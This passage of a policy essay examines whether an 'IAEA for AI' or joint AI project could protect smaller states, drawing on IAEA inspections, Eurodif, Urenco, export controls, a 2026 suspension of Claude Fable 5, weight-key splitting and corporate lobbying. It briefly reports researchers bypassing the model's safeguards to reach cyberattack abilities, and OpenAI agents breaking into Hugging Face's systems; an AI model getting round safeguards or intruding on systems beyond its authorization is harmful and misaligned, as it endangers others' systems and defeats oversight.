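States also argue over who may interpret the rules. A non-nuclear state can withdraw fuel from normal inspection to use it in submarines. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, wants to agree special arrangements with the IAEA's staff before they go to the Board. Other members want an open discussion among all interested states. Rauf agrees, because the first such agreement could become the standard for everyone. Brazil is developing its own nuclear-powered submarine and also opposes a uniform arrangement, so the dispute is not simply between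 strong and weak states.

### Who pays for what

Every member must contribute to the IAEA's regular budget, mostly in proportion to its income, and that budget pays for inspections. Technical cooperation, which provides poorer members with equipment, training and expert visits, depends mainly on a separate fund. The Board sets a target for that fund, but contributions are voluntary.

Compulsory payments therefore fund the service the richest members value most, while donations fund the one the poorest value most. A large donor that is displeased or short of money can reduce its contribution without breaking any rule. Poorer members have some leverage, because an increase in the inspection budget needs the support of two-thirds of the Board and usually a consensus. When an increase is proposed, they can ask for a higher technical cooperation target, although donors may still fall short of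 it.

The help can matter a great deal to a country with little medical equipment. In allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), Angola's ambassador credits the IAEA with support for cancer diagnosis and treatment, farming, water management and scientific training. Angola had just won election to the Board, so its ambassador was unlikely to criticize the agency. Still, Angola had already been receiving this kind of help as an ordinary member. A Board seat alone would not bring it nuclear technology, because supplier governments control their own exports.

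### What inspections offer smaller states

Most small states have little for inspectors to see. Countries with almost no nuclear material can use a simplified agreement that suspends most of the usual procedures, so unequal inspection is more insulting than burdensome for a state like Malawi.

Malawi also benefits when the IAEA inspects other countries. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its records and plants and confirmed that the programme had ended. Botswana and Mozambique could not have done this themselves, so without the IAEA they would have had to trust South Africa's word or what American intelligence agencies chose to tell them.

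In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match what it had declared. The finding alerted South Korea and Japan that their neighbour might be hiding material for a bomb, but it didn't stop North Korea from testing its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, explains why an accurate finding may change little. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't punish a state that breaks the rules. It can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. In Iran's case, the Council imposed sanctions that led to an agreement on tighter inspections and limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States badly weakened that agreement in 2018 by leaving it and restoring its own sanctions, and neither the IAEA nor the other parties could hold it to its commitments.

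### Iraq in 2003

Before the Iraq war, the US government wanted evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It pointed to aluminium tubes that it thought were for enriching uranium, and to reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, and that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion of Iraq began that week.

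American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. This confirmed what the IAEA had said in public while the United States, its most powerful member, was pressing for the opposite conclusion. On the definition of capture used here, this is strong evidence that the United States had not captured the inspectors on this question.

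The finding was still useful to other governments. Chile and Mexico, then temporary members of the Security Council, were under American pressure to support the war, and they could cite an international agency's evidence rather than only question Washington's. The United States and its allies never secured the Council's approval, though many countries also opposed the war for reasons unrelated to nuclear inspections.

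But the finding did not protect Iraq's people from war in 2003, because the United States had the means to invade without anyone's permission. An honest inspection can deprive a leading state of support, which may stop a government that needs it.

The United States later tried to block a third term for ElBaradei, but too few other members agreed, and the Board reappointed him in 2005. If the United States had been able to choose the Director General alone, his successors would have had good reason to be more careful about contradicting it.

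### What this means for an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI, and calls for a new institution multiplied in 2026. Wasil describes proposals for an agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and perhaps track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

The IAEA's unequal duties would be a poor model for an AI agency. Inspecting South Korea more closely than the United States makes some sense when the aim is to find new nuclear powers. But the most capable and potentially most dangerous AI systems are mostly in the United States and China. An agency that had the right to inspect Brazil but needed an invitation to inspect American and Chinese companies would add to Brazil's obligations while giving it little information about the models that might endanger it.

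If Washington and Beijing accepted inspections, a small state could benefit greatly even without a seat on the board, because it would receive evidence it could not collect itself, as South Africa's neighbours did. But the inspectors would need secure funding and a director whom the two leading states could not dismiss on their own. The small state should probably care more about these two safeguards than about an occasional turn on the board.

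The founders would also have to decide which states count as advanced. A rule based on where computers are located would favour Malaysia, while one based on who owns them would favour the United States even more. The Netherlands would qualify only if the rule also counted chipmaking equipment. States that do well under the chosen measure will have a reason to defend it later, as India did.

Negotiators should therefore limit these privileges before the treaty takes effect. In 1982, Spain proposed that the IAEA's Board grow automatically with the agency's membership, which would have made repeated amendments unnecessary. An AI treaty could include such a rule from the start. It could also make designated seats expire after ten years unless two-thirds of all members voted to renew them. At the IAEA, by contrast, the privileges continue unless members act to change them.

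If the leading states refuse to join on those terms, smaller states could still accept a weaker agency with real access to American and Chinese models, because it would probably give them more information than they would otherwise have. They should be much more reluctant to accept unequal seats in an agency that can't inspect the leaders. A coalition of smaller states could test the models sold in their own markets without accepting unequal seats, although it could not inspect data centres in the United States or China.

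## Does membership secure access to the technology?

An inspection agency mainly gives its members information, which nobody can take back once they have it. Members of a joint AI project would get something less secure, the use of a model that runs on machines in a particular country. That country's government can order the operator to cut off foreigners, or send police into the building. A member might own a tenth of the project and still be unable to use the model when it needed to.

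Governments met the same difficulty with enriched uranium and with rockets long before they met it with AI.

### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

In the 1970s France built a plant to enrich uranium, a step in making fuel for most nuclear reactors. The plant belonged to Eurodif, a company with shareholders in France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, the Shah of Iran lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion for the plant in 1974. In return, Iran could buy 10% of the plant's enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. The two governments' agreement also provided for training Iranian scientists and giving Iran access to the enrichment industry, according to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*.

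Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it little say. It owned 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's share of Eurodif was 10%. France owned the other 60% of Sofidif and could presumably decide how Sofidif voted. According to the shareholdings in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France also held 28% of Eurodif directly, which would have given it control of 53%.

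Iran never received any uranium from the plant, partly because of its own decisions. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran later wanted the uranium, but France refused to supply it. After a long legal dispute, France repaid the loan with interest. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Iran kept its shares, but under agreements reached in 1991 it had no access to the technology and no right to take uranium.

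Iran still owned its 10 percent share in 2009, thirty years after the revolution, when Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) called it a sleeping partner. The shares entitled Iran to dividends, although UN sanctions had by then frozen the foreign assets of its atomic energy organisation. Bostrom's proposal to sell foreigners shares in AI companies relies on similar property rights, which in Iran's case preserved a claim to money but gave no access to the product.

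Belgium and Spain did get fuel through Eurodif. They had working reactors, kept up their payments and had no serious quarrel with France, so nobody tested what their shares would have been worth in a dispute.

The Netherlands obtained firmer access to the technology. In 1970 it signed a treaty with Britain and West Germany that led to Urenco, a company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Urenco has a plant in each of the three countries, so Britain and Germany could not stop Dutch production by closing their own plants. But the arrangement also exposed the technology to theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they helped the government build nuclear weapons.

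### A satellite without a rocket

A country can also own a machine and still depend on someone else to use it. After their friendship treaty of 1963, France and West Germany developed Symphonie, a pair of satellites with ground stations that could carry television, radio, telephone calls and data, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. But Europe's joint rocket programme failed, and the two governments had to ask the United States to launch the satellites.

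The US State Department agreed on condition that nobody used Symphonie commercially. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, officials on the programme were convinced that Washington was protecting American manufacturers. Airbus grew out of companies that built the satellites, so this is one side's account. Washington could reply that France and West Germany belonged to Intelsat, whose treaty restricted competing systems, but American officials had also worried since the 1960s that helping foreign satellite makers would create competitors.

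American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. France and West Germany, which had paid for the satellites and controlled them in orbit, used them for experiments but could not sell telephone service over them.

The restriction protected the American satellite industry for a few years, but it also strengthened the French case for a European rocket and so helped to create a lasting competitor to American rockets. It can't have been the only cause, because France had wanted its own launcher for years, and in 1973, before Symphonie flew, European ministers approved the one that became Ariane. By the late 1980s Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

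The prospect of such a competitor might make a leading state more generous, but only if others could realistically build one. France paid most of Ariane's cost and had European partners with experienced engineers. Leicht's frontier AI project would cost far more than a rocket and would depend on American-designed chips from the start.

### A suppliers' club outside the IAEA

A country can pass every IAEA inspection and still be unable to buy a reactor. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. It has no founding treaty, and each member government applies the group's guidelines through national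 export licences.

The NPT promises its parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, but it leaves each supplier to judge what is possible. Many developing countries have complained that the suppliers tightened the terms of that promise without their participation.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so in principle any member can block a change. In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from its rules, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected, and the United States lobbied them hard. They dropped their objections that September, after India restated its voluntary promise not to test another weapon. China later used the consensus rule to block India's application to join the group for years. Ireland had the same formal veto as China, but far more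 to fear from annoying the United States.

Membership of an IAEA for AI might not secure supplies either. Brazil might open its data centres to inspectors, pass every test, and still need an American licence for its next shipment of chips.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American order of June 2026 was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations that used it to find weaknesses in their own software.

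The order arrived on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not quickly and reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in minimising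 the problem, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5, many of them in energy, water, health care or telecommunications, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Some were in France, Germany, Japan and Australia. A water company in an allied country lost access as completely as a hostile government would have.

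Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme.

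Nine days later the Commerce Department used the same phrase differently. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the department's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to more partners, including the foreign ones. Foreign partners therefore waited longer than those US organisations for Mythos 5, the more powerful version.

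Allied complaints may have helped, but based on the public record, the talks between Anthropic and Washington appear to have mattered more. The company trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, but made no comparable promise to other governments.

American customers had also lost Fable 5, which gave the US government a domestic reason to settle quickly. Future orders may not create the same pressure. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the government could cut off only foreigners, and American businesses would have little reason to object.

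European researchers drew opposite conclusions from the episode. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin says Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Fable 5 and wants it to secure access through contracts, backed by investment in data centres and trade threats. But Anthropic's foreign customers already had contracts in June, and the order overrode them. Röttger's plan therefore depends mostly on the threats, or on a contract that binds the American government as well as the company.

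### Britain's early access

Britain had no contract with Washington either, but American companies found its AI Security Institute useful. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos, while Germany's cybersecurity agency could only discuss the model with Anthropic, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*.

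That advantage shrank in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, perhaps because American testers had already finished testing it.

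It is unclear how much choice the companies had. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a request, whereas NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says the administration told the companies to withhold the models. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might treat a request much like an order.

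The Trump administration reversed its position in October. On October 12th Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that countries relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

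Britain regained its access within about three weeks of the September releases, without a vote or a treaty. It probably helped that American companies value the institute's work, and that letting British scientists test a model requires little of the US government. But the United States could withdraw access again without breaking any rule. Most small states have no comparable institute and would have less to offer in return.

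### Dividing control of an AI system

The users in these disputes belonged to no joint project, so the events can't show whether a treaty would have protected them. A treaty would at least have made the June order a possible breach, to which the other members could respond together. But it would probably have contained an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave. Members would be safer if the leading state could not easily cut them off.

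One way to protect members' access is to put data centres in several countries, as companies already do to run trained models. If the project had sites in Virginia, Canada and Germany, an American order to close the one in Virginia would leave the others working. Each host could still seize its own site or cut its power. If an American company ran the German site, Washington could also interfere with it by giving orders to the company's headquarters. The project would therefore need local operators who could keep the machines running without outside help, at least until the machines needed new chips.

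Training a new model across distant sites is much harder, because the machines must exchange intermediate results. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents, but frontier models are many times larger. A joint project would probably train its models in one country, or at a few sites close together, and the host could keep the next model for itself.

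Members could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among themselves, as Forethought's proposal for a project with nine founders suggests. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to unlock the model, and the secret key is the number 7. They choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and each receives one point on it:

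| Country | Its point on the line |
|---|---|
| Canada | (1, 11) |
| Germany | (2, 15) |
| Japan | (3, 19) |

Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One country alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. The project could require six of nine founders by replacing the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

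Banks and software companies already divide keys in similar ways, but an AI model raises a further problem. The computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. Some chips are designed to prevent this by decrypting data only inside a protected area. In 2025 academic researchers defeated such protections on Intel and AMD server chips with cheap equipment attached to the machine. A host government could do the same, and would have far more money and time. It could also press the chip's manufacturer for help, and the leading manufacturers are American. Computing directly on encrypted weights would avoid the problem, but it is far too slow for a frontier model.

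A divided key also gives the partners only a veto. If the American government seized the data centres, the partners could keep the weights locked, provided that no unlocked copy was already on the machines, but they would have no model to use. The American government would have the computers and probably most of the engineers, so it could train a replacement.

Members have more secure access if they hold their own copies of the model. If Canada had a complete copy of the weights and enough computers to run it, the US government could not enforce an order against that copy without Canadian cooperation. Copying the weights is technically simple, and anyone who runs a model with openly published weights already relies on a separate copy. The leading state could still withhold the next version, and an older model might be of little use against new cyberattacks.

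The leader would also have reasons to refuse to share copies of the model. With nine copies, a thief would have nine possible targets, and Urenco's partners had centrifuge designs stolen through a single Dutch subcontractor. Any country with a copy could also remove the model's safeguards. A compromise might give members copies of somewhat weaker models and keep the strongest under a divided key. Hospitals and tax offices could then keep working through a dispute, although defenders against cyberattacks might lose access to the strongest model when they needed it most.

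Members could use inspections to check whether the host was keeping its promises. Inspectors can already count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. Establishing what the chips are computing is much harder, and most methods for doing so are still being researched. The host might therefore give its partners one model while secretly training a better one. It could also expel the inspectors, as North Korea expelled the IAEA's in 2002. The expulsion would warn the other members, but they would need copies of the model or computers of their own to do much about it.

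### When access has lasted

Having a plant on its own territory has protected a state's access better than votes or shares have. The Dutch have enriched uranium at home for about half a century under a treaty with two larger countries. Iran invested in a plant in France but could not get its enriched uranium once relations between the two countries broke down. Belgium's experience suggests that a smaller participant can rely on a foreign plant for a long time if it stays on good terms with the host, but a state mostly wants guarantees for periods when relations are bad.

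Access has also returned quickly when the leading state gained little from withholding it. This was probably the case with Fable 5, once Anthropic had added its new filter, and with Britain's safety tests. The state would gain more from withholding a model that gave its owner a large military advantage, so a smaller participant's access is likely to be least secure when the model is most valuable.

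Suppose a joint project offers Portugal either 2% of the votes or a copy of a model no more than six months old, with the computers to run it. Under rules like those Forethought proposes, the votes would rarely change a decision, and they would not stop the host from closing the data centre. The copy would keep Portugal's hospitals running for a while even if the project collapsed. It would also be more secure than the access Britain regained in October, which depends on continued American consent. A coalition of smaller states could offer the same security with its own model, but that model would probably be weaker. Portugal would do well to take the copy, and to get the computers installed before it paid most of its contribution.

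## How companies gain influence over shared bodies

The US government could cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, but it relied on Anthropic to build the new filter that helped settle the matter. A shared AI body would similarly depend on a few companies for knowledge, and perhaps for the models themselves, no matter which governments sat on its board.

Companies rarely have votes in multinational bodies, so most of their influence is informal. The private donors to CERN's next collider, for example, have no seat. COMSAT, which cast the American votes in Intelsat, was an exception.

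### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies each have a lot at stake while the public's stake is divided among many people.

Suppose an international agency considers a safety test that would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each and be worth $2 a year to each of a billion people. Its benefits would total $2 billion a year and its costs $1 billion. But each company could sensibly spend almost $200 million a year to stop it, while most of the people who benefit would never hear of it and none would spend more than $2 to support it.

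Stigler looked for this pattern in the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances and were more exposed to competition from trucks. His theory does less to explain why Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the established companies had opposed it.

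It is harder for a company to get a rule it wants from a shared body, because it has to persuade many governments. But if the body decides by consensus, the company needs only one government to block a rule it dislikes. Companies should therefore find it easier to keep such a body weak than to get the rules they want from it.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people allege capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask an accuser to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if there were no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. A smaller participant might reasonably stay in a weakly captured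 body if the alternative was no body at all.

Evidence of intent is hard to get, but it exists for the tobacco industry. American lawsuits made public many internal papers from the cigarette company Philip Morris. Ong and Glantz (2000) used them to reconstruct the company's campaign against a passive-smoking study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization. The study cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much against it in one year.

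The agency's scientists published their results anyway, and the agency later classified passive smoking as a cause of cancer. Philip Morris intended to turn the agency from its purpose and acted on that intent, but it didn't succeed, so this was attempted capture.

### Depending on the industry for information

Officials can also come to favour an industry without any pressure. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or know socially. An official who spends every week with a company's engineers may sincerely adopt their view of which risks are serious. This may not meet the strict test for capture, because nobody intended it, but it can harm the public just as much.

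Companies are more likely to gain influence over a shared body that depends on them for information. Chatham House points out that even if companies publish what they learn about their models, outsiders will learn it late. Researchers at a shared laboratory might also notice less than those who work beside the developers, and the best researchers might prefer to work where the strongest models are. Chatham House mentions aerospace as an industry where companies must share safety information.

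But a legal duty may not be enough. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software involved in the crashes. An AI agency whose staff could not test a model themselves would be at least as easy to mislead.

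### Lobbying over AI rules

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of capture in AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts on American policy about how AI companies try to influence that policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which questions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence over academics, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

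These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel. They don't measure how often companies use a channel or whether it works. The study also covers only one country, during a period when it had few AI rules to capture.

Lobbying documents are better evidence of what a company wants than its public statements. In June 2023 *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties. The final law didn't apply that label to them, but other companies and several governments had also opposed it. By June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling for global regulation of AI. He may have wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for those OpenAI was selling,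 but a government that heard only his speeches would have misjudged what the company was asking for.

The fullest recent evidence concerns the code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, used interviews and lobbying papers to examine the process in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). They found that the large developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Civil society groups mostly attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

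The developers got only part of what they wanted. The first draft of the code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third draft made this optional. Companies had asked for a shorter list of risks, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on the most catastrophic ones, so company lobbying may not explain the change. The final version still required independent external testing in many cases, although large developers had criticised this requirement. Meta refused to sign the code.

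By the strict test, the record therefore shows unequal access and a clear effort to influence the code, but not that this effort diverted the whole code from its purpose. The companies clearly have ample money for lobbying. In October 2025 the same two groups calculated from the EU's lobbying register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year to lobby the EU, up from €113 million in 2023.

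### Who writes the standards

Laws on AI tend to use general phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" and leave engineers to decide what they mean. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the law requires.

A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The count treats consultants as industry representatives, though some may have had other clients. It shows who was on the committee but not who wrote which passage.

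*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, suggests that organisation and early information matter as much as wealth in such negotiations. It draws on a survey of American and European companies about their part in setting international standards. For product standards, European companies generally learned of proposals earlier and reported more success in changing them than American companies did, although the Americans had plenty of money and expertise. Germany, for example, has one main standards body that collects its companies' views and presents them abroad, while the United States has hundreds of competing bodies. The survey relied on what companies said about their own influence.

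Chinese institutions and companies lead or support several AI projects at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the ITU's effort to build a testing system for the general-purpose models behind most AI products. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. Huawei and China Mobile support another group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, alongside the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

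Company influence and state influence can be hard to separate. Huawei may profit if other countries adopt a method that its engineers already use, and the Chinese government may gain too. One lesson from Büthe and Mattli is that a small country needs to hear about a proposal while engineers can still change it. Togo can't send experts to every working group, but it could share the work and the cost with several other African countries.

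### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission just before the Geneva summit. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Its more than 40 founding members include an executive of the Chinese company ZTE and, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The US and Chinese governments have no members on the commission.

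On 9 July more than 45 organisations and experts published ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). ECNL, which promotes the rights of civil society groups, was one of them. The signatories objected to the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation, and argued that such groups too often have to comment "after priorities have already been established". They asked for independent members on the Commission, a regular way to contribute to its work, and an explanation of how it would relate to the UN's other AI bodies.

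The AI for Good Global Commission says that civil society is among the groups it brings together, and by August it was announcing more commissioners. Adding a few academics would answer part of the complaint, but the companies would still have been present when the Commission chose its first priorities.

Benioff's list of those priorities began with "strengthening AI infrastructure", which Nvidia and Amazon sell, and also included health, education, food security and disaster response. One of the Commission's three areas of work is trust in AI. InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) reports that members will look for a suitable level of intervention that does not restrict innovation. That starting point would suit companies facing regulation.

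None of this meets the strict test for capture. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* gives it no power to make rules and does not mention votes or a budget. The commissioners meet once a year and have not yet issued recommendations that could depart from the public interest. A friendly mandate does not prove capture either, though smaller participants may have good reason to dislike it.

Suppose the Commission later advised Togo on how to provide AI to its hospitals. Togo could rent computing from Amazon, share a regional data centre with its neighbours, or run a free model on modest machines. There would be a strong case for capture if the Commission kept recommending renting where another option was cheaper and worked as well, and drafts showed that company members had removed the alternatives. Amazon's profit would not be evidence of capture if renting was the best choice.

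African governments may still gain from taking part in the Commission. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, notes that the Commission's largest group of policymakers comes from Africa, including ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and that these policymakers could agree on shared priorities. The South African telecoms company MTN is also a member. The Commission gives a Togolese minister a chance to question the head of Nvidia in person, which would seldom happen otherwise.

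The more likely disappointment is that the Commission achieves little. It follows the model of the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. According to Munga, the Broadband Commission made more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 years but missed its target of getting everyone online. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

### AI company heads at the Security Council

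On 23 September 2026 France invited the heads of three AI companies to brief the UN Security Council: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. He asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

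Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Delangue was more worried about the imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He called openly published models important tools against this imbalance, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His company's business is built around such models, but his argument could still be right.

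The fourth briefer was Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. He asked governments to license frontier AI and told them not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he said that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it themselves.

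A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, criticised the choice of speakers. Apart from government representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South, although the journalist Maria Ressa co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio. The briefing left out AI's effects on work and inequality. The writer also thought the Council should have considered a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

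This resembles the agenda-setting that the experts in Wei and colleagues' study described. But the Council deals with peace and security, so it had its own reason to focus on weapons and loss of control. Governments also chose the speakers, and they had chosen differently a year earlier, in September 2025. The briefers expected then were the Secretary-General, Bengio and another academic, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

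The company heads who addressed the UN Security Council didn't get what they asked for. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* that Britain's foreign secretary agreed with the company heads. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any "new global governance structure", and the meeting ended without an agreement.

In this case the leading state's government had more influence than its most prominent AI companies. But the companies may have risked little by asking for rules that the US government had already refused. President Trump had rejected global control of AI in his UN speech the day before. We can't tell whether the companies sincerely wanted the rules without knowing what their lobbyists were telling the White House that month.

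### The companies' case

Companies have a strong case for taking part in these bodies. Their engineers know how a model was trained, where its safeguards fail and what happened in incidents that never became public. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue could describe the attack and the defence better than a diplomat could. A safety body that refused to hear from him would know less about the risks it was set up to reduce.

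Rules that ignore how the technology works can also fail. The June order against foreign users of Claude Fable 5 cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. An agency that banned "dangerous" models without asking engineers how to measure the danger might ban harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

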